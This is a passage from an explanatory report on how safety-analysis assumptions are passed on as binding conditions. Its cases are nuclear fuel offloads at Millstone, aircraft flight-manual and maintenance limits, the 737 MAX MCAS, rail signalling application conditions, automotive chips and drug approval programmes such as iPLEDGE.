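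For most of the plant's life, the crews didn't wait that long. According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), they began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those ten. In another outage, they began moving part of the core before 150 hours. The company had not analysed whether the pool could take the extra heat.

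#### The cooling margin

The pool had two heat exchangers, each able to remove about 1 megawatt of heat with the water at 125°F (52°C), and the shutdown cooling system had two much larger ones, each designed for about 6.4 megawatts (NRC, 1996). In a 1995 calculation, the company put the heat load after a full offload at about 6.6 megawatts, more than three times what the pool's own exchangers could together remove at 125°F. The calculation deliberately assumed more old fuel in the pool than the plant's licence allowed.

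In most of the outages with early offloads, the actual heat load exceeded the design capacity of the pool's exchangers. Operators made up the difference by connecting the shutdown cooling system, and between 1980 and 1991 they did so without a written procedure. With the added cooling, the heat load never exceeded the available capacity, and the water never passed its design limit of 150°F (66°C). NRC concluded that the early offloads had no actual safety consequences.

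They used up margin that the company had not measured. After a contractor analysed the shorter wait, the company reported to the NRC in October 1993 that the water could have gone above 150°F.

#### The 1995 amendment

In July 1995, the company asked NRC to let it offload the full core routinely. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, records that George Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned against the request that August. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years. NRC held a public meeting near the plant on 8 November and granted the amendment the next day.

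The company had proposed three controls: waiting at least 100 hours after shutdown, keeping the pool at or below 140°F (60°C), and having both halves of the shutdown cooling system in working order. The new waiting time was shorter than either of the old ones, but the company now had more support for it. It had added pipework so that either half of the shutdown cooling system could cool the pool. It had also calculated that the water would peak at 138.7°F with one pump out of action in each cooling system. In a harsher case, with a full offload only 36 days after the previous refuelling and no pump failures, the calculated peak was 144.4°F, well short of boiling. If all cooling stopped at the worst moment, the company calculated that the operators would have about five hours before the pool boiled.

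The company had asked for the controls to become technical specifications. NRC staff refused, partly because the existing specifications already required written procedures for refuelling and partly because the controls did not meet the criteria for a limiting condition. Instead, the staff added a separate licence condition, which requires the company to refuel "in accordance with the controls proposed in" its own application and to update the safety analysis report to match. The condition has the force of a licence but does not state a waiting time or temperature, so a reader has to look in an attachment to the 1995 application to find the limits.

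#### Four violations and two enforcement actions

In May 1999, NRC cited the company for four violations:

1. Between 1974 and 1991, it departed from the refuelling described in its safety analysis report without the written evaluation that 10 CFR 50.59 requires.
2. Between 1980 and 1991, it used the shutdown cooling system to help cool the pool without documented instructions.
3. In 1988, when it applied to store more fuel in the pool, it described offloads after 150 and 250 hours without disclosing that its actual practice was different.
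4. In its October 1993 report, it described early offloading as a possible scenario and omitted the dates of at least seven outages when full offloads had begun before 150 hours.

None of these charges was for breaching a 150-hour or 250-hour limit, because the licence contained no such limit. NRC had to rely on the licensee's general duties to evaluate changes, write procedures and give NRC complete information. If the licence had included the waiting times, an inspector with a clock and a logbook could have established the first breach in 1974, 25 years before the citation.

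NRC found that the company had shown careless disregard for its requirements, but it imposed no fine for the four violations. Three were too old for a civil penalty, and the company had waived the time limit on the fourth. NRC said it would have used its discretion not to impose a fine in any case, because Unit 1 had closed permanently, the company had kept all three Millstone units shut for about two years to deal with the underlying problems, and it had replaced nearly all of its management.

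NRC had already fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997, in a separate action for other violations, including failures to keep the plant as its licensing documents described and to correct discrepancies promptly. NRC regarded the early offloads as further examples of the same poor safety culture.

#### Why "abnormal" was not a limit

The company had offloaded the full core in most outages, although its report called this case "abnormal" or "emergency". NRC accepted that these words could imply that full offloads would be rare, but could not conclude that they were a specific commitment to limit how often full offloads happened. It therefore cited only the timing of the offloads and took no action over their frequency.

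Several facts supported that reading. The company had told NRC staff about its full offloads at a meeting in June 1988. NRC had accepted the plant's design for removing the full core when it approved earlier licence changes. It also encouraged full offloads to reduce risk while a reactor was shut down, and had taken no action against other plants that did them routinely.

The argument on the other side was reasonable, because the analysis of a full offload generally rested on less demanding assumptions than the analysis of a partial one, and that is easier to defend if full offloads are rare. In 1989, for example, NRC had accepted a pool temperature of up to 212°F (100°C) for the abnormal case, against 150°F for the normal one. But "abnormal" does not specify a number of offloads per decade, so an inspector could not have said which one was too many. A British inspector would have the same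 difficulty even under Licence Condition 23, which covers implicit limits. The waiting times were specified in hours, so NRC could at least compare them with the plant's records.

#### Finding the commitments

The NRC then looked at whether other plants had the same problem. Thompson (1997), in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, told the Commission that the safety analysis reports of a number of plants contained many discrepancies, and that some plants were not complying with certain licence conditions. At Millstone, the company's investigation found errors and omissions in its safety analysis report, and found that the plant's administrative process would not have kept that report accurate even if staff had followed the process exactly.

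The commitments were also scattered across several kinds of document, and both the NRC and some of the companies had trouble retrieving them. Safety analysis reports varied in detail from plant to plant, and the rule on updating them required only that each update match the original's level of detail. Two companies with similar reactors could therefore have quite different duties, depending on how much their engineers had written down decades earlier.

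Thompson recommended that companies explicitly mark new commitments in future letters to NRC, which would take little effort. Thompson left for later the decision on whether to require them to compile their old commitments, because a company might have to review every document it had ever submitted.

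## Aircraft limits that bind pilots and maintainers

In commercial aviation, a manufacturer analyses the safety of an aircraft design, the FAA certifies it, and airlines operate the aircraft. The airlines' pilots and mechanics have to keep the analysis's assumptions true for decades, though they had little or no part in the analysis. US regulations therefore assign responsibility for different assumptions to different people.

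| Assumption in the safety analysis | Who has to keep it true | Where the condition appears | Rule that binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays below its maximum speed | Pilots | Limitations section of the flight manual | 14 CFR 91.9 |
| A hidden fault lasts no longer than a set number of hours | Airlines and mechanics | Airworthiness limitations in the maintenance instructions | 14 CFR 91.403 and 43.16 |
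| Engines rarely shut down in flight | Airlines | Rules for long flights on two engines | 14 CFR 121.374 |
| Pilots recognise a malfunction and correct it in time | Pilots | Procedures and training | None that can guarantee the response |

### From a test flight to a legal limit

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, test pilots take off and land in a crosswind to show that the aircraft remains controllable. Suppose the strongest crosswind in those tests is 30 knots. Whether 30 knots becomes a legally binding limit depends on why the tests didn't include a stronger wind.

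If the test pilots had almost no rudder left in a 30-knot crosswind, that figure is limiting and has to go in the limitations section of the flight manual. If they had plenty of control left but never met a stronger wind during the tests, 30 knots is only the "maximum demonstrated crosswind". The FAA's draft circular *Airplane Flight Manual* allows the manufacturer to put such a figure elsewhere in the manual. A pilot who lands in a 33-knot crosswind therefore breaches an operating limitation in the first aircraft but not in the second, although the airline may have a lower limit of its own.

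Two sets of rules turn the test result into a binding limit. The certification rules in the FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (14 CFR 25.1581 to 25.1587) require the manufacturer to supply a manual with each aircraft. The manual must state the aircraft's operating limitations, including speeds, weights, altitudes and the minimum crew. The FAA approves these parts, and the manual must keep them distinct from anything unapproved. *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (14 CFR 91.9) forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft "without complying with the operating limitations" in its approved manual. This binds every pilot to the limits of whichever aircraft they are flying, so the FAA doesn't have to copy those limits into each airline's licence. US-registered aircraft must also have a current manual available on board.

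The exact wording of a limitation determines what counts as a breach. The manual must state that pilots may not "deliberately" exceed the maximum operating speed in climb, cruise or descent, unless they are authorised to do so for flight testing or training. A gust that briefly pushes the aircraft past the limit is therefore not a breach. Manufacturers allow for gusts by setting the limit below the speeds that test pilots have reached safely.

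Pilots may not be allowed to fly in a condition even when a test shows that the aircraft can handle it. The FAA draft normally limits the tailwind for take-off and landing to 10 knots. If a manufacturer shows that its aircraft can handle 15, the manual can give the higher figure, but with a statement that this is not operational approval to exceed 10.

### Limitations and procedures

A flight manual also contains procedures, such as the steps to take after an engine fire, but these are less binding than limitations. The FAA draft recommends words such as "must" and "prohibited" for limitations, and advises manufacturers to avoid them in the rest of the manual so that pilots don't mistake other text for "unwritten limitations". It suggests a notice saying that procedures are "provided as guidance" and that airlines may develop equivalent ones. In an emergency, a pilot may depart from the rules,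 including limitations, as far as the situation requires.

This flexibility is useful because an airline with several types of aircraft may want similar checklists for all of them, and a procedure written before an aircraft enters service may turn out to be awkward in practice. But a safety analysis may depend as much on pilots carrying out a procedure as on them staying below a speed. The certification rules also exclude from the manual any procedure that counts as "basic airmanship", so an analysis could rely on an action that isn't in the manual.

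To close that gap, the FAA, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on assessing aircraft systems, asks manufacturers to make sure the manual contains every crew action they relied on to reduce the severity of a hazard. Pilots can then at least find out what the manufacturer expects of them.

### Calculating a maintenance interval

Some assumptions depend on mechanics. Suppose an aircraft has a main hydraulic pump and a backup that runs only when the main pump stops, and that losing both would be catastrophic. The backup could fail without anyone noticing, so mechanics have to test it at regular intervals set by the safety analysis.

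Let a be the backup pump's failure rate per flight hour, b the main pump's failure rate, and T the number of flight hours between tests.

1. The backup works immediately after a test. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about at, as long as this number is small.
2. That chance rises steadily from 0 to aT before the next test, so its average is aT/2.
3. The chance that the main pump fails in any given hour is b. If the two pumps fail independently, the average chance per hour of losing the main pump when the backup has already failed is b × aT/2, or abT/2.

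The usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA circular traces this figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the systems' share of the accident rate equally among them.

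If each pump fails once in a million hours, the interval follows directly:

T ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶) = 2,000 hours

An aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach this limit in 200 days. If nobody ever tested the backup during a working life of 60,000 hours, the average risk would be about 30 times the target.

### The limit of one in a thousand

The average understates the risk on some aircraft. By the end of 2,000 hours, the chance that the backup has already failed is two in a thousand. If it has, only the main pump prevents a catastrophe, and the risk is one in a million per hour, a thousand times the target.

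A very reliable main pump would make the average even more misleading. If it failed only once in 100 million hours, the formula would allow 200,000 hours between tests. Nearly a fifth of backup pumps would have failed by then, but the average risk would still meet the target.

FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule published that August, limits this risk directly. It applies where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical, that a catastrophe would still be "remote" after any one hidden failure, and that, for each active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. For the two pumps, this means aT can't exceed 1/1,000, which cuts the interval from 2,000 hours to 1,000 and the average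 risk to half the target.

The FAA circular's example is more cautious than the averaging formula because it uses the hidden failure's full probability instead of half. If the main pump failed once in 100,000 hours, the backup's chance of having failed would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The backup would therefore need a test every 100 hours, compared with every 200 hours under the averaging formula.

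The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to hidden failures much more widely. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would cover even a hidden failure that could cause harm only alongside three or four others. In the final rule, the FAA kept the limit for catastrophes caused by two failures and moved the wider version into guidance. In the guidance, the FAA also recognises that frequent testing can do harm, because mechanics may introduce more faults than they find if a test requires them to take complicated equipment apart beside the runway.

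Regulators prefer not to rely on mechanics for this. Manufacturers should first try to eliminate the hidden failure, for example with a sensor that alerts the crew, and then consider automatic tests or checks by pilots. If the backup pump tested itself before every two-hour flight, T would be 2 and the average risk would fall to one in a trillion per hour.

### Certification maintenance requirements

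When no better solution is practical, the test can become a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task that the manufacturer establishes during certification as part of the aircraft's approved design. FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011) links the selection of these tasks to the assumptions in the safety analysis.

A draft replacement, the FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, describes the process. Engineers list a candidate task for each significant hidden failure, with its interval and the danger it guards against. A committee of manufacturer, airline and FAA representatives may then review the list. An ordinary maintenance task can sometimes replace a candidate if it serves the same purpose and is done at least as often. But if one hidden failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic, as with the pumps, the draft calls for a certification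 maintenance requirement. The FAA makes the final decision.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires approved tasks to be listed in the airworthiness limitations section of the maintenance instructions. Unless the FAA has approved an alternative, 14 CFR 91.403 prohibits anyone from operating the aircraft if these tasks have not been done on time, and 14 CFR 43.16 requires mechanics to follow the section when they do the work. Missing a required test is therefore a breach even if the backup pump works.

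Airlines can get a short extension for one aircraft in unexpected circumstances, if the manufacturer's document allows it and the local regulator agrees. The FAA draft warns against using repeated extensions as a substitute for good management.

It also warns that a run of tests that find no failures may not justify a longer interval. In the backup pump calculation, about one test in a thousand should find a failed pump when the tests are 1,000 hours apart. Even if the pump failed twice as often as the manufacturer assumed, an airline would still have a 37% chance of 500 clean tests in a row. A longer interval generally needs worldwide fleet data showing that the original failure rates were too high, followed by a new calculation.

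If the original rates were too optimistic, the FAA can shorten the interval through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that applies to aircraft already in service.

### Long flights on two engines

The pump calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. The same assumption matters when a twin-engine airliner crosses an ocean, because if one engine shuts down, the other has to keep running until the aircraft reaches an airport.

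US airlines generally need FAA approval to fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. These flights are called extended operations, or ETOPS. The approval relies on a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight. An airline can't promise that its engines will keep running, but it can count and investigate shutdowns. Under 14 CFR 121.374, it must calculate the shutdown rate over a rolling 12 months and review its operations if the rate goes above a threshold.

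The last column below gives a rough estimate of the chance of losing both engines. Either engine can fail first, and the other must then fail during the diversion, so the risk per flight hour is about 2r²D, where r is the shutdown rate for each engine and D is the number of hours to an airport.

| Approved time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours that trigger a review | Diversion time in the estimate | Estimated risk per billion flight hours |
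|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | More than 0.05 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | More than 0.03 | 3 hours | 5.4 |
| Over 180 minutes | More than 0.02 | 5.5 hours | 4.4 |

In the North Pacific, the middle threshold applies up to 207 minutes. The estimates are pessimistic because they place the aircraft at its maximum distance from an airport throughout the flight. The threshold has to fall as flights go further from an airport because, in these estimates, doubling the diversion time at a constant shutdown rate doubles the risk. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter.

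A small airline can exceed a threshold through bad luck. Five twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate a total of 40,000 engine hours, so one shutdown in that year gives a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours. This may be why exceeding a threshold leads to a review and a report to the FAA within 30 days instead of an automatic ban.

The regulation also protects the assumption that the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause two shutdowns on one flight. Airlines must therefore avoid doing work on both engines in the same visit if an error in that work could disable them. If they can't avoid it, they must use different mechanics or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work.

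### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people and showed that the assumption was wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

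#### What Boeing assumed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's analysis while the crash investigations were under way. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and that trained crews would follow memorised emergency steps. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

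Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the test didn't simulate the sensor fault that might have triggered MCAS, so the pilots didn't face the fault's other effects. These included warnings that airspeed readings disagreed and that altitude readings disagreed, and a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall.

Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to respond promptly. Aviation rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. If a failure that frequent would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots corrected it, they could fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times without exceeding the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would also have ruled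 out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the accident.

#### What the pilots faced

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high during take-off from Jakarta. The stick shaker activated, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

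A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually found that two cut-out switches stopped the movement, and landed safely.

Neither crew had learned about MCAS from the manuals. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' operating procedures, and the computer-based course for pilots moving from older 737s did not explain it. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about MCAS. As a result, manuals and training materials at US airlines lacked information about it.

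Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The revised manual described the effects of a faulty sensor and required pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, a sensor fault set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The crew used the switches, but the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were back in their normal position about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

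The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. On all three flights, the crews responded differently from what Boeing had assumed, and two of the flights crashed. This is hard to reconcile with one failure in 10,000, although three flights can't give a reliable failure rate, especially since investigators examined them because of the crashes.

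#### What changed

Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after ordering changes. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree substantially. MCAS can act only once each time the aircraft's angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also revised the emergency procedures, and pilots had to train in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX again.

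The NTSB had asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA's 2024 circular implements part of the aircraft certification law that Congress passed in 2020. Manufacturers should now verify that the expected warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Pilots and human factors specialists should help with this review, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests.

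The circular is voluntary guidance, and its calculations have a large gap because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If reviewers judge that the warnings are clear and the workload is reasonable, the analysis can treat the pilots' response as successful. In the formula for broken assumptions, this amounts to assigning zero probability to the assumption failing. Inventing a number with little evidence might be no better.

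#### Could a written limit have secured the assumption?

A flight manual could have included the sentence "Pilots must correct unwanted stabiliser movement within four seconds." This would have been legally clear but almost useless. A pilot can choose to stay within a speed limit, but can't choose to recognise an unfamiliar fault while distracted by several alarms, and punishing a slow response wouldn't make the next pilot faster.

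The FAA could also have set a written condition requiring every MAX pilot to practise this failure in a simulator, with all the alarms it causes. Airlines can comply with such a condition, and inspectors can check the training records. The practice would have made the right response more likely, though not certain, and might have revealed the problem before the aircraft entered service.

A ban on taking off with an unresolved disagreement between the two sensors might have kept the Lion Air aircraft on the ground, since the fault was already present on its previous flight. The ban would not have helped the Ethiopian crew, whose sensor readings diverged shortly after take-off. The software change covers both cases because it stops MCAS from acting on the faulty reading, even if the pilots have not identified the fault.

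## Conditions handed on to system builders, doctors and patients

A company that makes a signalling module, a car chip or a medicine often can't know how people will use it. An AI developer has the same problem when other companies build its model into their products. Each has to guess the use, analyse the product's safety for that use, and tell the next organisation what must be true for the analysis to hold.

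Rail and car engineers must deal with each of these conditions before they can finish the safety case for the larger system. American doctors can rely much more on their own judgement, except with a small group of drugs that a pharmacist may dispense only after checks.

### Application conditions in rail

Bitsch and Gough (2012) point out in *Safety-related Application Conditions* that railways increasingly assemble signalling from several suppliers' modules and therefore need clear boundaries between the products. A "safety-related application condition" marks such a boundary. It is a rule that a product's user must follow for the product's safety case to remain valid.

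The European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, EN 50129, requires suppliers to state these conditions. A new edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) in its British version, came out in May 2026, and the previous edition remains available until May 2029. The standard covers safety cases at three levels:

- A generic product safety case covers a reusable product, such as a computer platform.
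- A generic application safety case covers a combination of products for one type of use.
- A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as a particular line.

Each safety case inherits the conditions of the safety cases it depends on. The 2003 edition, quoted in Lyngby and Johansen's *Safety Assessment Report* (2021), requires engineers to show that each condition is either fulfilled or "carried forward" into the new safety case's own conditions. Ireland's rail regulator asks for the same in O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, and accepts only the third level of safety case as grounds for putting a system into service. Engineers can close a condition that doesn't apply by recording the reason, for example that it concerns overhead electric wires and the line has none.

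The standard mostly specifies what evidence a project must present and leaves open who does the work. A condition can therefore pass correctly through three safety cases without reaching anyone who has agreed to comply with it.

### From Siemens to the Danish railway

In Denmark, a Siemens module lets trains with the newer European train control equipment run on lines that still have an older Danish system. Lyngby and Johansen assessed its safety case for Banedanmark, which manages the state railway's infrastructure. Their assessment shows how the conditions about the track and its equipment reached the organisation that could keep them:

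1. Siemens built the module on an existing computer platform, whose safety case came with its own conditions. Siemens closed some of them with evidence, covered others in the module's application rules, and passed the rest on.
2. The module's safety case concluded that the module was safe enough under certain conditions. Condition 8 required someone to fulfil the rules about infrastructure, which Siemens did not control.
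3. Siemens sent these rules to Banedanmark.
4. Banedanmark confirmed by email that it accepted them, and entered them in its own record of hazards.

Siemens also transferred three hazards to Banedanmark and then marked them "closed" in its own log. "Closed" meant that another organisation had taken the hazard on, so an engineer who read only the Siemens log could easily think the hazards had been resolved.

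Another condition, in early versions of the safety case, required trials of the module in real operation. The trials produced four errors, none of which the assessors considered a safety problem, so they closed the condition. Siemens later deleted the rules behind it with Banedanmark's cooperation. However, the assessors noted that the trials, which used software version 03.00.07, did not explicitly cover the next two versions.

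Engineers can also move a duty from a machine to a person. In 2021, participants in a hazard workshop decided that the module should no longer apply the brakes after six minutes in one situation with unreliable speed readings, because responding was the driver's responsibility. They found no hazard in the change, but it made the driver's response more important.

### A condition that nobody wrote down

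In October 2017, a train in north Wales approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, despite a temporary limit of 30 km/h meant to give people on the crossing time to see it coming. There was no accident. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that the signalling designers had relied on a condition missing from their written requirements.

The Cambrian Coast line has no lineside signals. According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a central computer sent speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab, but lost all temporary limits whenever it restarted, which happened 10 to 12 times a year. A second system then reloaded them. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the second system to a lower safety level than the railway needed, so the company added a human check. After each restart, signallers had to compare the limits on their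 display with a printed list before they let trains run.

This check works only if the display gets its information independently of the reloading process. Suppose reloading fails once in a million hours and signallers miss one failure in a thousand. Trains would then run without their limits about once in a billion hours, which is roughly what the European rules required. But if the fault that stops the reloading also makes the display show the old limits, signallers would miss every failure, and trains would run without their limits about once in a million hours.

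Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software. The requirements did not explicitly specify separate data paths, and RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know they were needed. The team used one part of the program for both jobs. When that part failed on the night of 19 October, the limits did not reload, but the display still showed them as active. A signaller who compared the display with the printed list would have found that they matched. Three trains passed the next morning before the driver of a fourth reported a problem.

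The project's reviewers had a chance to find the gap. Ansaldo had adapted the reloading system from one for a French high-speed line. It had no product safety case because the French customer had not required one. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised its most serious category of comment about the lack of an independent assessment, but closed the comment after reading the French customer's review of the whole signalling system. After that review, but before the French system entered service, engineers changed it to keep the temporary limits in permanent memory. This removed the need for a human check on the French line, but the Welsh line kept the earlier design.

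RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which owns the line, adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023) reports that the rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2023. The control centre had changed its practice much sooner, and its staff now restart the computer a second time and check the limits against a separate data logger.

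### A safer setting that never reached the first site

When people learn something on a later project, they also need to pass the resulting conditions back to earlier customers. At Norwich Road level crossing in Norfolk, equipment installed in 2000 detected approaching trains by passing an electrical signal through the rails and the train's wheels. If it stopped detecting a train, a timer kept the barriers down for a set period. The manufacturer's default was 16 seconds, and the maximum was 99.

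Engineers on a later project, between Bedford and Bletchley, also planned to use 16 seconds. They changed the setting to 99 seconds during tests before the new signalling there entered service in 2004, because that was the closest they could get to the 120 seconds in the railway's design principles. RAIB (2020) could not establish whether anyone then reviewed the crossings in Norfolk. Network Rail accepted the equipment for wider use in 2008, but neither its certificate nor a revised one in 2009 mentioned the timer.

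On 24 November 2019, the equipment stopped detecting a train that was 28 seconds from the crossing, and the barriers rose 16 seconds later. Two cars crossed, one of them clearing the track less than half a second before the train arrived. Fallen leaves had probably contaminated the rails, and almost all the trains on the line were new, with wheels so alike that they kept only a narrow strip of rail clean. If the timer had been set to 99 seconds, the train would have reached the crossing before the barriers rose.

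The Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" in RAIB's *Near miss at Norwich Road level crossing, 24 November 2019* (2020). Under current rules, a change like the one at Bedford would require an updated trial certificate that every trial site would have to comply with. But the regulator, ORR, wanted lessons from signalling projects to spread more widely than that, and asked Network Rail whether its response went beyond a review of standards for introducing new products (ORR, 2024).

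### Car parts designed for an imagined car

Chip companies often design a microcontroller before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip company imagines a plausible car, derives safety requirements from it, and lists its assumptions of use in a manual.

Suppose the manual assumes that a separate circuit checks the chip every 10 milliseconds and cuts power to the steering motor if the chip stops responding. The company that builds the steering system, the integrator, must confirm that its design does this. If its circuit checks only every 50 milliseconds, the integrator can fit a faster one, show through a new analysis that 50 milliseconds is fast enough for this car, or ask for a different chip.

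The integrator has to do this work because only the integrator knows the actual car. A chip company with hundreds of customers can hardly inspect all their designs. ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, so contracts between car makers and their suppliers are usually what make it binding.

### What an approved use binds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for particular uses, called indications, after judging the evidence for them. The indications limit the uses the manufacturer may promote. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom it was not approved. The company paid $3 billion to resolve these and other allegations.

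Doctors have much more freedom. In the United States, they can lawfully prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a use outside its indications, if they judge it medically appropriate. An indication therefore works like a context element in a safety case diagram. It defines the use for which the FDA found the drug safe and effective but doesn't require doctors to keep to it.

This freedom has benefits. Companies may never run trials in children or in people with a rare disease, and a strict ban would leave some of these patients with no treatment. But the freedom also means that much prescribing goes beyond the evidence the regulator judged.

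Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a national survey of US doctors to study the use of 160 drugs in 2001. They estimated that 21% of use was off-label and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all use was both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label rate varied widely between drugs and reached 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug.

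In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec to see whether they came to harm. The patients' doctors recorded the reason for each new prescription, and about 12% of the prescriptions were off-label. That share was lower than in the American survey, which covered different drugs and kinds of doctor.

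| Use | Harmful drug events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted rate compared with approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 |

The 10% difference for well-supported off-label use could be due to chance, but the 54% difference for poorly supported use was too large for that. The study was observational, so some of the excess may reflect sicker patients for whom approved drugs had already failed. Still, the results suggest that the strength of the evidence matters more than the label. Banning all off-label use would stop many prescriptions that appear about as safe as approved ones.

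### Checks before the pharmacist can dispense

Since 2007, US law has allowed the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug when it considers a warning on the label too weak. A REMS can include "elements to assure safe use", which can require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, patients to enrol in a register, or laboratories to report a test result before each supply of the drug.

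The manufacturer is the duty holder and must run the programme. The FDA can seek a financial penalty if it does not. Doctors and pharmacists are bound by the conditions because they can't prescribe or dispense the drug without joining the programme.

Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. The iPLEDGE programme for the drug began in 2006 and became a REMS in 2010. Originally, a patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and another each month. She also had to use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence. The doctor entered the test result in the system, and the patient answered questions about the risks. The pharmacist then checked the system and could lawfully dispense the drug only if it gave authorisation, with a limit of 30 days' supply.

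The programme checks for pregnancy much more thoroughly than it checks why the drug was prescribed. A doctor can prescribe isotretinoin off-label for milder acne, and the patient takes the same tests. That is sensible for this hazard, because the risk to a fetus doesn't depend on how severe the acne is.

#### Did iPLEDGE prevent pregnancies?

The evidence that the stricter checks reduced pregnancies is weak. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin and colleagues, 2011) compared iPLEDGE with the previous programme, in which doctors put a yellow sticker on the prescription to confirm a negative pregnancy test. Among 9,912 courses of treatment in a Californian health system, the rate of fetal exposure was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under the old programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE. There were only 29 exposures in total, so the difference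 could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies reported to the FDA among patients taking isotretinoin. The number peaked at 768 in 2006 and was between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. The fall is encouraging, but these are counts of reports, not pregnancy rates. Closer tracking may have inflated the 2006 figure, and the number of patients taking the drug also changed.

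A negative pregnancy test shows only that the patient was probably not pregnant on the day of the test. For the next 30 days, meeting the condition depends on contraception, which neither the doctor nor the pharmacist can observe. More paperwork at the pharmacy does little to reduce that part of the risk.

It can also delay treatment. Under the original rules, a patient who missed the seven-day window for collecting her first supply had to wait 19 days before she could try again. In 2023, the FDA told manufacturers to remove this waiting period and to let doctors allow home pregnancy tests during treatment.

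#### Why the clozapine programme ended

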